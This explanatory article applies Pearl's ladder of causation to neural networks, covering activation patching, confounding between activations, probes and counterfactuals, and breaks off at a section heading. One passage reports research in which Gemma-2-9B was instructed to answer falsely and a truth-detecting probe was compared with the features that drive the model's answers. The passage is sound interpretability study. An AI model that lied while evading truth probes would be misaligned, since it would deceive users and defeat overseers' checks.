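# Pearl's causal hierarchy applied to deterministic, fully observable neural networks

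## What are Pearl's three rungs, and how is a trained network a causal model?

Pearl's causal hierarchy, or the ladder of causation, sorts questions about cause and effect into three rungs by the kind of information needed to answer them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed it from the 1990s onward. Rung 1, association, covers what an observer can learn from watching a system. Rung 2, intervention, covers what happens when somebody changes the system. Rung 3, the counterfactual, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Epidemiologists usually have rung 1 data, such as hospital records, but want answers to questions on rung 2 or rung 3, so much of the theory of causal inference deals with the assumptions needed to get those answers from such data.

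Since about 2020, researchers have applied the same theory to artificial neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a line of text, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Activation patching is a standard experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers run the network on one input, overwrite some activations with values from a run on another input, and see how the output changes. They describe their results in causal language, and many cite Pearl.

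In a short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, Pearl explains that controlled experiments cannot settle rung-3 questions about people because nobody can take the subjects who received a drug and run the trial on them again without it. But a researcher can run a network on the same input as often as necessary, reading every activation and overwriting any of them. How much of the causal-inference toolkit this makes unnecessary depends on some exact definitions.

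### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Underneath the hierarchy lies an object with the name of structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as four things, (U, V, F, P(u)):

- U is a set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model.
- V is a set of endogenous variables, whose values the model itself determines.
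- F is a set of functions, one for each variable in V. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes, its "parents", which may lie in V or in U.
- P(u) is a probability distribution over the values of U.

Their simplest example is a game in which a player throws two dice, U1 and U2, and a scorekeeper writes down the sum X = U1 + U2 and the difference Y = U1 − U2. Each of the 36 possible throws has probability P(u) = 1/36. An observer who learns that the sum is 2 knows that both dice came up 1, so the difference must be 0. Suppose instead that the scorekeeper writes down 2 for the sum whatever the dice show. The probability that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6, because what the scorekeeper writes doesn't affect the dice.

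Pearl's do-operator represents the scorekeeper's action. The operation do(X = 2) replaces the function for X in F with the constant 2 and leaves P(u) and every other function unchanged. X no longer depends on its usual causes, but anything that depends on X is still computed from it, using the new value. In this example, P(Y = 0 | X = 2) is 1, while P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is 1/6.

A unit is the individual case that a causal question is about, such as one throw in the dice game or, usually, one patient in medicine. Formally, it is one value u of the exogenous variables. The functions in F contain no randomness, so a unit fixes the value of every variable in V, and the only uncertainty in the model is about which unit one is looking at. Bareinboim and colleagues write Yₓ(u) for the value that Y takes for unit u after the intervention do(X = x).

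### The three rungs in one example

A hypothetical drug from the same chapter shows how much the answers on different rungs can differ. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant patients have hypertension, and 95 percent of them do. Doctors give the drug to 90 percent of the patients with hypertension and 10 percent of those without it. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70 percent of the resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive.

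On rung 1, the drug looks good. The hospital's records would show that 74 percent of patients who took it survived, compared with 32 percent of those who didn't take it.

On rung 2, the drug looks bad. If a health official gave it to everybody, only the resistant 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if the official withheld it from everybody. The records are misleading because the doctors had mostly treated patients who were resistant anyway, which epidemiologists call confounding.

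A rung-3 question is about particular patients in hindsight, such as what fraction of those who went untreated and died would have lived on the drug. Patients who went untreated and died make up 48.3 percent of the population. The drug would have saved only the resistant ones among them, who make up 1.05 percent of the population, so the answer is 0.0105 / 0.483, or about 2.2 percent. No trial can sample this quantity directly, because the patients are dead. Bareinboim and colleagues could compute it only because they had written the functions down themselves.

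The calculation for each rung adds up P(u) over the units u that meet a condition, and only the condition differs. For rung 1, the condition is Y(u) = y in the unmodified model. For rung 2, it is Yₓ(u) = y in the model after an intervention. For rung 3, it combines outcomes for the same u in two or more versions of the model, such as a patient who died untreated but would have survived under do(X = 1). Rung 3 is a problem in medicine because a patient can't be both treated and untreated at the same time.

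Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate the three rungs for networks in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their example is refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. The table lists questions like theirs next to the ones about the drug.

| Rung | Question about patients | Question about a network |
|---|---|---|
| 1, association | Do patients who took the drug survive more often than patients who did not? | Do the activations at this layer differ between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers? |
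| 2, intervention | What share of patients would survive if everyone took the drug? | How often would the model refuse if a researcher set these activations to a chosen value? |
| 3, counterfactual | Would this patient, who went untreated and died, have survived on the drug? | Would the model have refused this prompt, which it answered, if these activations had taken that value? |

Joshi and colleagues strictly limit what a researcher can claim from each answer. A yes to the rung 1 question about the network means that a researcher could predict refusal from the activations. It does not mean that the layer produces the refusal, or even that later layers use the information.

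Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that data from one rung are almost never enough to answer questions on the rung above. The theorem concerns an investigator who has data but not the functions, which is the normal situation in medicine and the social sciences. In a footnote, they say that an investigator who has the mechanisms themselves can "read off" any causal fact by calculation or simulation, and they give molecular biology and Newtonian physics as examples. A trained network is another example, and arguably the best one.

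### A network written as a causal model

A feedforward network, in which the computation runs one way from input to output, fits the definition without any forcing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small one:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

X is the input, H1 and H2 are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. U contains only X, V contains H1, H2 and Y, and F contains the three functions that compute them.

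The functions come from the weights, the numbers that training adjusted. In a typical layer, a neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (Machine-learning papers often call a neuron a "unit", but "neuron" avoids confusion with the causal term.) The weights stay fixed after training, so they belong to F, as the doctors' prescribing habits do in the drug model. Joshi and colleagues list editing the weights as a separate kind of intervention. Editing a weight changes a function for every later input, whereas patching changes a value during one run.

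P(u) is the odd one out. In medicine there is a population of patients whether or not anyone studies it. For a single run of a network, the input is simply given, and no probability comes into it: Asiaee notes that the outcome of running one input under one intervention is a list of values and not a distribution. It becomes random only when somebody samples the inputs or the interventions, which means that P(u) is a choice of prompts that the researcher makes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, go further and leave probability out of their definition of a causal model altogether, since the networks they want to describe are deterministic. They also treat feeding in an input as an intervention on the input variables. The difference is one of bookkeeping, and either version gives the same output for the same run. (A chatbot that picks its next word at random does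 so after the network has computed its scores, and the random draw then needs an exogenous variable of its own.)

Large language models fit the scheme as well. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) state the idea in a section title of *The Hydra Effect*: "the compute graph is the causal graph". They study a 7-billion-parameter transformer, the usual architecture for language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to that list the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small feedforward block, the MLP. The architecture prevents attention from using later tokens, so nothing at a later token can cause anything at an earlier one.

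The researcher chooses what counts as a variable in such a model, and therefore how many variables it has. A variable can be a whole layer, an attention head (one of several parallel parts of an attention block), or a single neuron. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats many of these choices as special cases of patching a subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of activations that need not line up with individual neurons. Each choice gives a legitimate structural causal model of the same network, but a fact about a whole layer may not separate cleanly into facts about its neurons.

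A neural network's code specifies its causal graph, meaning which variables affect which others, whereas in medicine this is often in dispute. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, and so only recovers the architecture. A researcher therefore learns very little from finding that an early neuron affects the output. It is more useful to ask how large the effect is, on which inputs it occurs, and what the neuron's value represents. McGrath and colleagues call their position "almost the opposite" of most real-world causal analysis, because they know every parameter of the causal model and can read all the variables at once, but there are enormous numbers of parameters and hardly any of them has an obvious meaning.

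### Activation patching, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of the same network. Their example uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and the procedure goes like this:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, and choose a component, such as the MLP in one layer at one token.
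2. Run the network on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store the component's activation.
3. Run the network on the Colosseum prompt and record the output, which should favor "Rome".
4. Run the Colosseum prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, replace its activation with the stored one, and let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
5. Compare this output with the one from step 3. If the network has moved from "Rome" toward "Paris", the component matters for the answer.

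Researchers then repeat steps 4 and 5 for other components, often for every layer or every attention head, and map the results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the input that supplies the activation the source and the input that receives it the destination. If h is the component, the patched output is the value of y on the destination input under do(h = h(source)). This is exactly Pearl's do-operator, because a constant, here the value of h from the source run, replaces the function that normally computes h. Everything upstream of h or parallel to it keeps its value from the destination run.

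A worked example from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one hidden neuron holds the sum of the first two. The network outputs 9 on the input (1, 3, 5) and 15 on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the neuron holds 4 in the first run and 9 in the second, so replacing its value in the first run with its value from the second should change the output to 9 + 5 = 14. Neither input gives 14 on its own, so this prediction is much more specific than "the output will change". One such result is only a piece of evidence, because the hypothesis has to hold for other pairs of inputs too.

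Language models need a finer measure than right or wrong. Before a model picks a word, it gives every candidate a score, the logit. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and rescale it:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" is the Eiffel Tower run and "corrupted" is the unpatched Colosseum run. If the differences were 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect would be 6/8, or 0.75, and we would say that the patch restored three quarters of the behavior. The effect can also be above 1 or below 0 because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a patch can overshoot the clean behavior or push the model the other way. Asiaee cuts such values off at 0 and 1 because the statistical method in that paper requires a bounded score.

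The direction of patching is one of several choices that change what the experiment tests. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether a component is enough to restore the behavior. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one, or noising, tests whether the behavior persists without the component's normal value. They warn that the two are not symmetric.

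The choice of source prompt also affects which components patching identifies. If the destination is "The Colosseum is in", patching from a prompt about the Louvre identifies components that process the landmark. Patching from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies components that process the language, and may leave recall of the fact unchanged. Some researchers use no source prompt and instead replace the component's activation with zeros or its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer pairs of prompts, because the two prompts can differ in one thing and match in the rest.

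The two runs must also line up token by token, so that it is clear which activation should replace which. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from misspelled or altered words, therefore drops every example in which the clean and corrupted prompts have different numbers of tokens. For the remaining examples, it overwrites the activations at all the altered positions in a layer at once, then does the same for all the unaltered positions in a separate run. To save computing time, it does this only at every fifth layer and the second-to-last. It otherwise follows Zhang and Nanda's procedure.

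### Two subjects that share a vocabulary

Research on neural networks and causality covers two subjects. Some researchers use networks to model cause and effect in the world, such as how a drug affects patients. Others study the network itself as a causal system, and activation patching is one of their methods. Results from one subject can sound like objections to the other.

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) use networks as tools for causal modeling in *The Causal-Neural Connection*. They define a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which each function in F is a small feedforward network. Such models are flexible enough to match any structural causal model on all three rungs. But training one only on observational data almost never guarantees that it will get interventions right, because many models fit the observations equally well and give different predictions about interventions.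 The paper quotes Pearl's similar claim that deep-learning systems with only rung-1 data and no causal model will never answer questions about interventions.

That limit applies to what a network can learn about its environment, not to how well a researcher can know the network. The tables in this literature that place kinds of machine learning on the ladder also classify the learner's access to its environment. Bareinboim and colleagues put supervised learning on rung 1 and reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and sees the results, on rung 2. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts the multi-armed bandit, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning, on rung 2.

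Suppose somebody trains a network on the hospital's records to predict survival only from whether a patient received the drug. It will learn to output 74 percent for treated patients and 32 percent for untreated ones. Switching an untreated patient's input to "treated" therefore raises the output from 32 percent to 74. This is a true causal effect of the input on the output, in a system whose mechanism is fully known, and anyone can check it by running the network twice. But the network is a poor causal model of the hospital. As a claim about patients, the increase is badly wrong, because giving everyone the drug lowers survival from 40 percent to 25.

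McGrath and colleagues state that they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason about causes. Whether language models do so doesn't affect patching, which would work the same way on a network that had learned nothing about causation.

### Five small networks

Real networks are too large to check by hand, so a toy example is useful. Heimersheim and Nanda use one with a logical AND and a logical OR to show that noising and denoising can pick out different components. The example here extends that idea to five small networks.

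Each network has two inputs, a and b, which are independent fair bits: each is 0 or 1 with probability one half, whatever the other is. Each has three hidden neurons, and these are the same in all five networks:

h1 = a, h2 = a, h3 = b

The networks differ only in how they compute the output y.

| Network | Output function |
|---|---|
| COPY | y = h1 |
| IGNORE | y = h3 |
| XOR | y = h1 xor h3 (1 if exactly one of them is 1) |
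| OR | y = h1 or h2 (1 if at least one of them is 1) |
| AND | y = h1 and h3 (1 if both are 1) |

As a structural causal model, each network has U = {a, b} and V = {h1, h2, h3, y}. F contains the three copying functions and one output function from the table. The four units are the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and P(u) gives each a probability of 1/4. An arrow runs from a hidden neuron to y only if changing that neuron can change y for some setting of the others. In COPY, h1 is the only parent of y, and h2 has no children. In OR, both h1 and h2 are parents of y.

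Weights could implement all of this. A single neuron can compute AND by switching on when h1 + h3 reaches 2, or OR by switching on when h1 + h2 reaches 1. No single neuron of this kind can compute XOR, so the XOR output function stands for a small block of further neurons. The model leaves these out, much as a researcher who treats a whole layer as one variable leaves out the neurons inside it.

Without any intervention, the five networks give these outputs:

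| Input (a, b) | COPY | IGNORE | XOR | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

COPY and OR give the same output on every input, although their wiring differs. Patching works on these networks as it does on a language model. Patching h1 from the source input (1, 0) into the destination input (0, 0) means running the network on (0, 0) under do(h1 = 1). h2 and h3 keep their value of 0 from (0, 0), so the output function receives 1, 0, 0 instead of 0, 0, 0.

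## Why does epidemiology need assumptions about confounding, and does patching?

Confounding is an association between two variables that comes from a common cause rather than from an effect of one on the other. The doctors in the drug example produced it by treating mostly resistant patients. Hormone replacement therapy is a well-known real case. Women take it to relieve the symptoms of menopause, and by the 1990s it also seemed to protect their hearts. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 pooled analysis of the observational studies, in which women on combined estrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease. But in 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial with over 16,000 women, found that heart disease was 1.29 times as frequent with the combined therapy as with a placebo.

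Nobody had assigned the women in the observational studies to take hormones or go without. According to *Getting It Right*, an article on clinical trials, the users were leaner, smoked less, exercised more, had more education and saw doctors more often than other women. These differences could lower their risk of heart disease whatever the hormones did. Confounding may not be the whole explanation, though. Most women in the trial started the therapy long after menopause, and *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the risk may be different for younger women.

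### What epidemiologists do about it

A randomized trial breaks the link between a treatment and its usual causes. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as replacing the function that normally decides who gets the treatment with a random draw unrelated to any other variable. Women who exercise are then as likely to get the placebo as women who don't. The experimenters can do this without listing possible common causes, but running a trial takes money and permission. Critics of the hormone trial called it wasteful or even unethical because half the women would miss out on the therapy's supposed benefits.

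When nobody can run a trial, epidemiologists usually try to compare like with like. They sort people into groups z by characteristics in the records, compare treated and untreated people within each group, and average over the whole population. This is back-door adjustment:

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formula gives the right answer if z meets two conditions. It must not include any effects of the treatment, and it must block every back-door path, which is a chain of causal links between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. In the drug example, one such path runs from the drug back to hypertension, from there back to resistance, and then forward to survival. Adjusting for hypertension blocks it, even if nobody recorded who was resistant. Patients with hypertension make up 23.75 percent of the population. With the drug, all of them survive, along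 with 1.64 percent of the other patients:

0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

Without the drug, the survival rates in the two groups are 70 percent and 30.7 percent, and the same sum gives 0.40. These are the correct rung-2 answers, computed from the same records that made the drug look good.

Adjustment works here only because the doctors chose treatments based on hypertension alone. If they had also considered how robust a patient looked, without recording it, the formula would have given a wrong answer and the records would not have shown the error. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this condition "no unmeasured confounding". The formula also needs positivity: every treatment being compared must occur in every group.

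An instrumental variable can help when the common cause is missing from the records. Suppose a clinic holds a lottery for free hormone prescriptions, and winning makes a woman more likely to take hormones. If an epidemiologist assumes that winning affects her heart in no other way, they can compare winners with losers without knowing anything about their habits. Wang and colleagues point out that determining the average effect requires a further assumption, for example that the effect is much the same for everyone.

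Pearl's do-calculus is more general than the back-door formula, which is one of its results, and can find answers where no adjustment works. It has three rules for rewriting an expression that contains a do-operator, and a causal diagram determines when each rule applies. The first rule adds or removes an observation, the second exchanges an intervention for an observation, and the third adds or removes an intervention that has no effect. If some sequence of steps removes every do-operator, epidemiologists can estimate the effect from their records. If no sequence does, the effect can't be determined from the diagram and the records. The calculus assumes that the diagram is correct.

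Epidemiologists use sensitivity analysis to estimate how much confounding could affect a result, without removing it. For example, they might calculate how strongly an unrecorded habit would have to influence both hormone use and heart disease to make a harmful therapy look protective.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Outside randomized trials, all of these methods need causal assumptions in addition to the records, and the causal hierarchy theorem explains why. Unlimited rung-1 data would give an investigator the exact probability of every combination of values of the endogenous variables. Bareinboim and colleagues say that rung 2 "collapses" to rung 1 if every model that fits these probabilities also matches the true model's predictions for every intervention. Rung 3 collapses to rung 2 if every model that fits the results of all possible experiments also matches the true model's predictions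 for every counterfactual. According to the theorem, for almost any structural causal model, neither collapse happens.

Here, "almost any" means that the models with a collapse form a set of measure zero. Such models may exist, but a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them. No model has a collapse between rungs 1 and 2. Whatever the true model is, another model produces the same observations but gives different results under some intervention.

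In one of their examples, two models produce identical records of who took a treatment and who recovered, but the treatment has an effect in only one of them. In the first model, treatment and recovery are unrelated coin flips, so half the patients recover with or without the treatment. In the second, the treatment would cure an additional quarter of all patients, but those patients never take it. If everyone took the treatment, the recovery rate would stay at 1/2 in the first model and rise to 3/4 in the second.

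The theorem assumes essentially only that the system's mechanisms run in some order without loops. In its setting, the investigator has no causal diagram. With a correct diagram, no unrecorded common causes, and positivity, rung-1 data determine the effect of every intervention. But the diagram has to come from somewhere other than the data. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of the theorem that holds even when the investigator knows the order of the variables in time. They conclude that no statistical test can verify assumptions strong enough to justify causal conclusions in general.

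### Confounding between activations

Unlike epidemiologists, researchers studying a trained network have the causal diagram and can record every variable. The activations still share causes, as variables in epidemiology do, because the network computes all of them from the same input.

In COPY, one of the five small networks, the input bit a sets both h1 and h2, and the output is y = h1. In the recordings, h2 is 1 on the inputs (1,0) and (1,1), and the output is 1 both times, so P(y = 1 | h2 = 1) = 1. To find P(y = 1 | do(h2 = 1)), a researcher runs all four inputs with h2 set to 1. The output still follows h1, which is 1 on only two of them, so the probability is 0.5. Setting h2 to 0 also gives 0.5. Nothing in the network depends on h2, and its perfect association with the output comes entirely from a.

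The recordings can't reveal this, because h1 and h2 always have the same value. They show that the output is 0 when both are 0 and 1 when both are 1, and they contain no case in which the two differ. Four functions of h1 and h2 fit:

| Output function | Share with y = 1 when h2 is recorded as 1 | Share with y = 1 when h2 is recorded as 0 | Share with y = 1 under do(h2 = 1) | Share with y = 1 under do(h2 = 0) |
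|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = h1 (COPY) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y = h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y = h1 or h2 (OR) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| y = h1 and h2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

So the gap between rungs 1 and 2 exists inside networks, even when somebody has recorded every activation on every possible input.

Overwriting h2 supplies the missing information. On the input (0,0), setting h2 to 1 leaves the output of COPY at 0, whereas a network with y = h2 would switch to 1. The two interventions in the table together distinguish all four functions. They create a state that the network never reaches by itself, with h1 and h2 unequal, and whether that matters is a separate question. But the researcher doesn't have to assume anything about confounding, because the new value of h2 doesn't depend on a or on anything else upstream, including causes nobody has thought of. Patching doesn't need random assignment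 either, since the patched and unpatched runs can use the same input.

Larger networks behave the same way. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits in which ink hue correlated with digit size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers' outputs differed from the shape-based labels 26 percent of the time, as often as labels based purely on hue would have.

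Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that more observational data would not help. If two models fit all the observations but predict different results for some share of the interventions, no method that learns only from observations can guarantee an error rate below half that share. In COPY, the recordings don't determine the output when h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. Two of the four functions give 0 there and two give 1, so any guess is wrong for half of them.

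### Why adjustment can't replace the intervention

The common cause in COPY is known, so an epidemiologist would try to adjust for it. For a = 0, the adjustment formula requires P(y = 1 | h2 = 1, a = 0), the share of runs with output 1 among those with h2 = 1 and a = 0. No runs meet both conditions, so the share is 0/0. Adjusting for h1 fails for the same reason. In the drug example, adjustment worked because the doctors were inconsistent, so each group contained both treated and untreated patients.

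Positivity fails for every activation in a deterministic network. Given the full input, one value of the activation has probability 1 and every other value has probability 0, so rerunning the same prompt never produces a different value.

Identifying a causal effect can require positivity even when every variable is recorded. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, consider a diagram with three variables, all of them recorded. If positivity holds, meaning that P(x | z) is above zero for every x and every z that occurs, the adjustment formula gives the effect. Without any positivity assumption, the effect is not identifiable, so models with the same diagram and the same recorded data can imply different effects. Chen and Darwiche also warn that assuming positivity can contradict the knowledge that a variable is deterministic.

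In some networks, adjusting for less than the full input is enough. In AND, where y = h1 and h3, estimating the effect of h1 from recordings requires no adjustment. P(y = 1 | h1 = 1) and P(y = 1 | do(h1 = 1)) are both 0.5, because a and b are independent and a affects the output only through h1. If a and b were correlated, adjusting for h3 would recover the effect of h1, as long as all four combinations of a and b still occurred.

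In a simple feedforward network of realistic size, the equivalent would be to hold fixed all the other activations in the same layer. There may be thousands of them, with continuous values, so two different prompts will practically never match on all of them, and there will be no matching groups within which to compare prompts. The researcher could fit a smooth curve to the recordings and extrapolate, but the answer would then depend on the choice of curve. The network's weights would give an exact answer, but using them means patching, which is running the remaining layers on the altered activations.

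### The wiring is known already

Knowing which neurons feed into which doesn't solve the problem either. The last two functions in the table, "h1 or h2" and "h1 and h2", have the same arrows and produce the same recordings. But under do(h2 = 1), the output is always 1 with "or" and is 1 only half the time with "and".

Knowing the wiring does remove the need for causal discovery, the branch of causal inference that tries to work out the diagram from data. Discovery is hard in medicine. As Wang and colleagues explain, A → B → C and A ← B → C imply the same pattern of independence between the variables, so they can't be distinguished by that pattern alone. Many methods also assume faithfulness, meaning that the data show no independence beyond what the diagram implies. COPY violates this assumption because h1 gives no further information about the output once h2 is known, even though h1 is the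 output's only direct cause. A method that relied on faithfulness could therefore delete the only real arrow into y.

Nobody needs such a method for neurons. Researchers looking for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behavior, start from the known connections and prune them. A method called ACDC, for example, removes connections one at a time by patching and keeps those whose removal makes the behavior worse. (A diagram of human concepts, such as "the prompt is in French", is not in the code, and finding one is a different problem.)

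Even a richer map of causal links may reveal little about what a network has learned. *The Tangled Web They Weave* maps links between groups of neurons in small classifiers and finds structures of similar size in trained networks and networks with random weights.

### What this means for probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Probing is a rung-1 method because it uses recorded activations without changing the network. A probe that read h2 in COPY would predict the output perfectly, even though the network doesn't use h2.

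*Probing Classifiers* (2021) already counted this limitation among the method's main ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the probe may not even detect the right property. Word frequency is correlated with part of speech, so a probe for nouns may partly detect how common a word is. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), linear probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on correlations of this sort. Better statistical control doesn't move probing to a higher rung of Pearl's hierarchy. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) introduces a probe that controls for correlated features, but still describes it as observational and unable to establish causal structure.

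To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to intervene on the network. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. How well a probe could detect a property was uncorrelated with how much the model needed it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) raises the same concern about models that do their intermediate reasoning in activations instead of written words, and also relies on interventions to test what the models use.

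Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made the comparison within a single probe. They told Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, to answer true-or-false questions falsely, and examined a probe that detects truth from the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features, and ranked the features by how strongly the probe relied on them and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would have produced fewer than one.

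Tiwari and colleagues then removed features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for random features, so even the probe-only features had some effect. When they repeated the test with five random seeds, the difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 10.5 percent versus 5.9 percent. The shared features also had an advantage from the start, because the second ranking measures how the model's output responds to changes, which no recording of activations can provide.

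## Can the counterfactual for a single input be computed exactly?

Tiwari and colleagues measured how often answers flipped across many prompts, but a rung-3 question is about one case. Suppose a patient takes a drug and recovers. Whether the drug cured her depends on what happened and what would have happened to her without the drug, and nobody can observe both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The effect on a unit u is Yt(u) − Yc(u), where Yt(u) is its outcome under the treatment and Yc(u) is its outcome under the control condition.

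Holland describes two ways around the problem. The statistical solution replaces the effect on one unit with an average over many. A randomized trial measures Yt on some units and Yc on others, and the difference between the two means estimates the average effect. But if effects vary a lot from unit to unit, even a careful estimate of the average may be irrelevant to the effect on a particular unit.

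The scientific solution is to assume that something stays the same. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the light come on believes the switch turned it on, because the room was dark a moment earlier. Holland identifies two assumptions behind this reasoning. Temporal stability means that the response doesn't depend on when the test takes place. Causal transience means that an earlier test doesn't change the unit enough to affect a later one. Scientists can make both assumptions plausible for laboratory equipment, though in Holland's view they can never be certain of them. Neither is plausible for a fourth grader who has just spent a year on a new arithmetic program.

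### Abduction, action, prediction

An investigator who has the functions can calculate the unobserved outcome. Pearl sets out the method in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the first chapter of his book *Causality*. He asks whether Joe, who took the treatment in a randomized trial and died, would have lived without it. Half of the subjects in each group died.

Suppose there are two equally common types of people. One type dies if treated and recovers otherwise, and the other recovers if treated and dies otherwise. Pearl's method then has three steps:

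1. **Abduction:** use the evidence to update P(u), the probabilities of the exogenous variables. Joe took the treatment and died, so he belongs to the type that the treatment kills.
2. **Action:** replace the function that determined Joe's treatment with the constant "untreated", as the do-operator does.
3. **Prediction:** compute the outcome in the modified model, using the updated probabilities. Joe recovers.

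But the trial would have had the same results if the treatment did nothing and half the subjects were going to die anyway. In that model, Joe dies with or without the treatment, so the probability that he would have recovered untreated is 0, whereas in the other model it is 1. A larger trial of the same kind would not help us choose between the two models.

Abduction often leaves uncertainty because the evidence fits more than one unit. In AND, the small network with y = h1 AND h3, h1 copies the input bit a and h3 copies b. Suppose a researcher has a record that h1 and y were both 0 but has lost the input. Then a must have been 0, but b could have been 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under do(h1 = 1), the output would equal b, so the probability that it would have been 1 is 0.5. If the researcher still had the input, the answer would be 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (0,1). The textbook *Patterns,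 predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the general case, in which the evidence narrows U down to a single unit and the counterfactual is therefore a fixed value rather than a random variable.

### What experiments can reach when each unit comes only once

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) derives Holland's problem from the broader assumption that a unit can undergo each causal mechanism at most once. For example, a patient's body responds to a drug under one set of conditions. Even if an antidote reversed the response, the patient might have developed a tolerance, so a second test would in effect test a new unit with unknown characteristics.

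This assumption still allows some rung-3 experiments. Nobody can run a mechanism twice on the same unit, but a variable often feeds into several mechanisms, and experimenters can sometimes give one mechanism a different value from the others. Raghavan and Bareinboim call this counterfactual randomization. In their example, an AI system issues speeding tickets based on traffic-camera footage, and auditors suspect that it penalizes certain car colors. Color could also affect tickets indirectly, if pedestrians and other drivers react to a red car in ways that change its speed. The auditors therefore change the color only in the footage. The system then processes footage of a blue car that has been recolored red but still moves at its original speed.

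Experimenters can also record a person's intended action and then override it. In a trial, doctors could write down what they would prescribe before a random draw decides the treatment. The results would show how the drug works out for patients who would normally go untreated. In Pearl's notation, this result is on rung 3 because it combines the treatment patients would normally get with the outcome of a different one.

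Raghavan and Bareinboim prove a limit on what such experiments can sample, even if experimenters can separately set the value each variable passes to each of its effects. To check whether experimenters can sample a given quantity, they list every variable it depends on, directly or indirectly. If the same variable appears in the list under two different conditions, experimenters can't sample the quantity. The outcomes with and without the drug form such a pair, which is Holland's problem. The question about patients who went untreated and died also fails, because it involves both the outcome they had and the one they would have had on the drug.

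*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that investigators can't work out these remaining quantities indirectly, even with a correct causal diagram and data from every experiment that the once-only assumption permits. They would need stronger assumptions, for example about the form of the functions.

Such data can still narrow the range of possible answers. In a simulated addiction program, ordinary trial data put the average benefit of assigning everyone to counseling between −1.3 and 1.6 on the researchers' scale, so it wasn't clear whether everyone should be assigned to it. When the researchers also recorded who would normally have received counseling, the range was 5.7 to 11.6 for participants who would have gone without it and −2.5 to −0.1 for those who would have received it. The best policy was therefore to give counseling only to people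 who wouldn't normally have received it.

### Running the same input again

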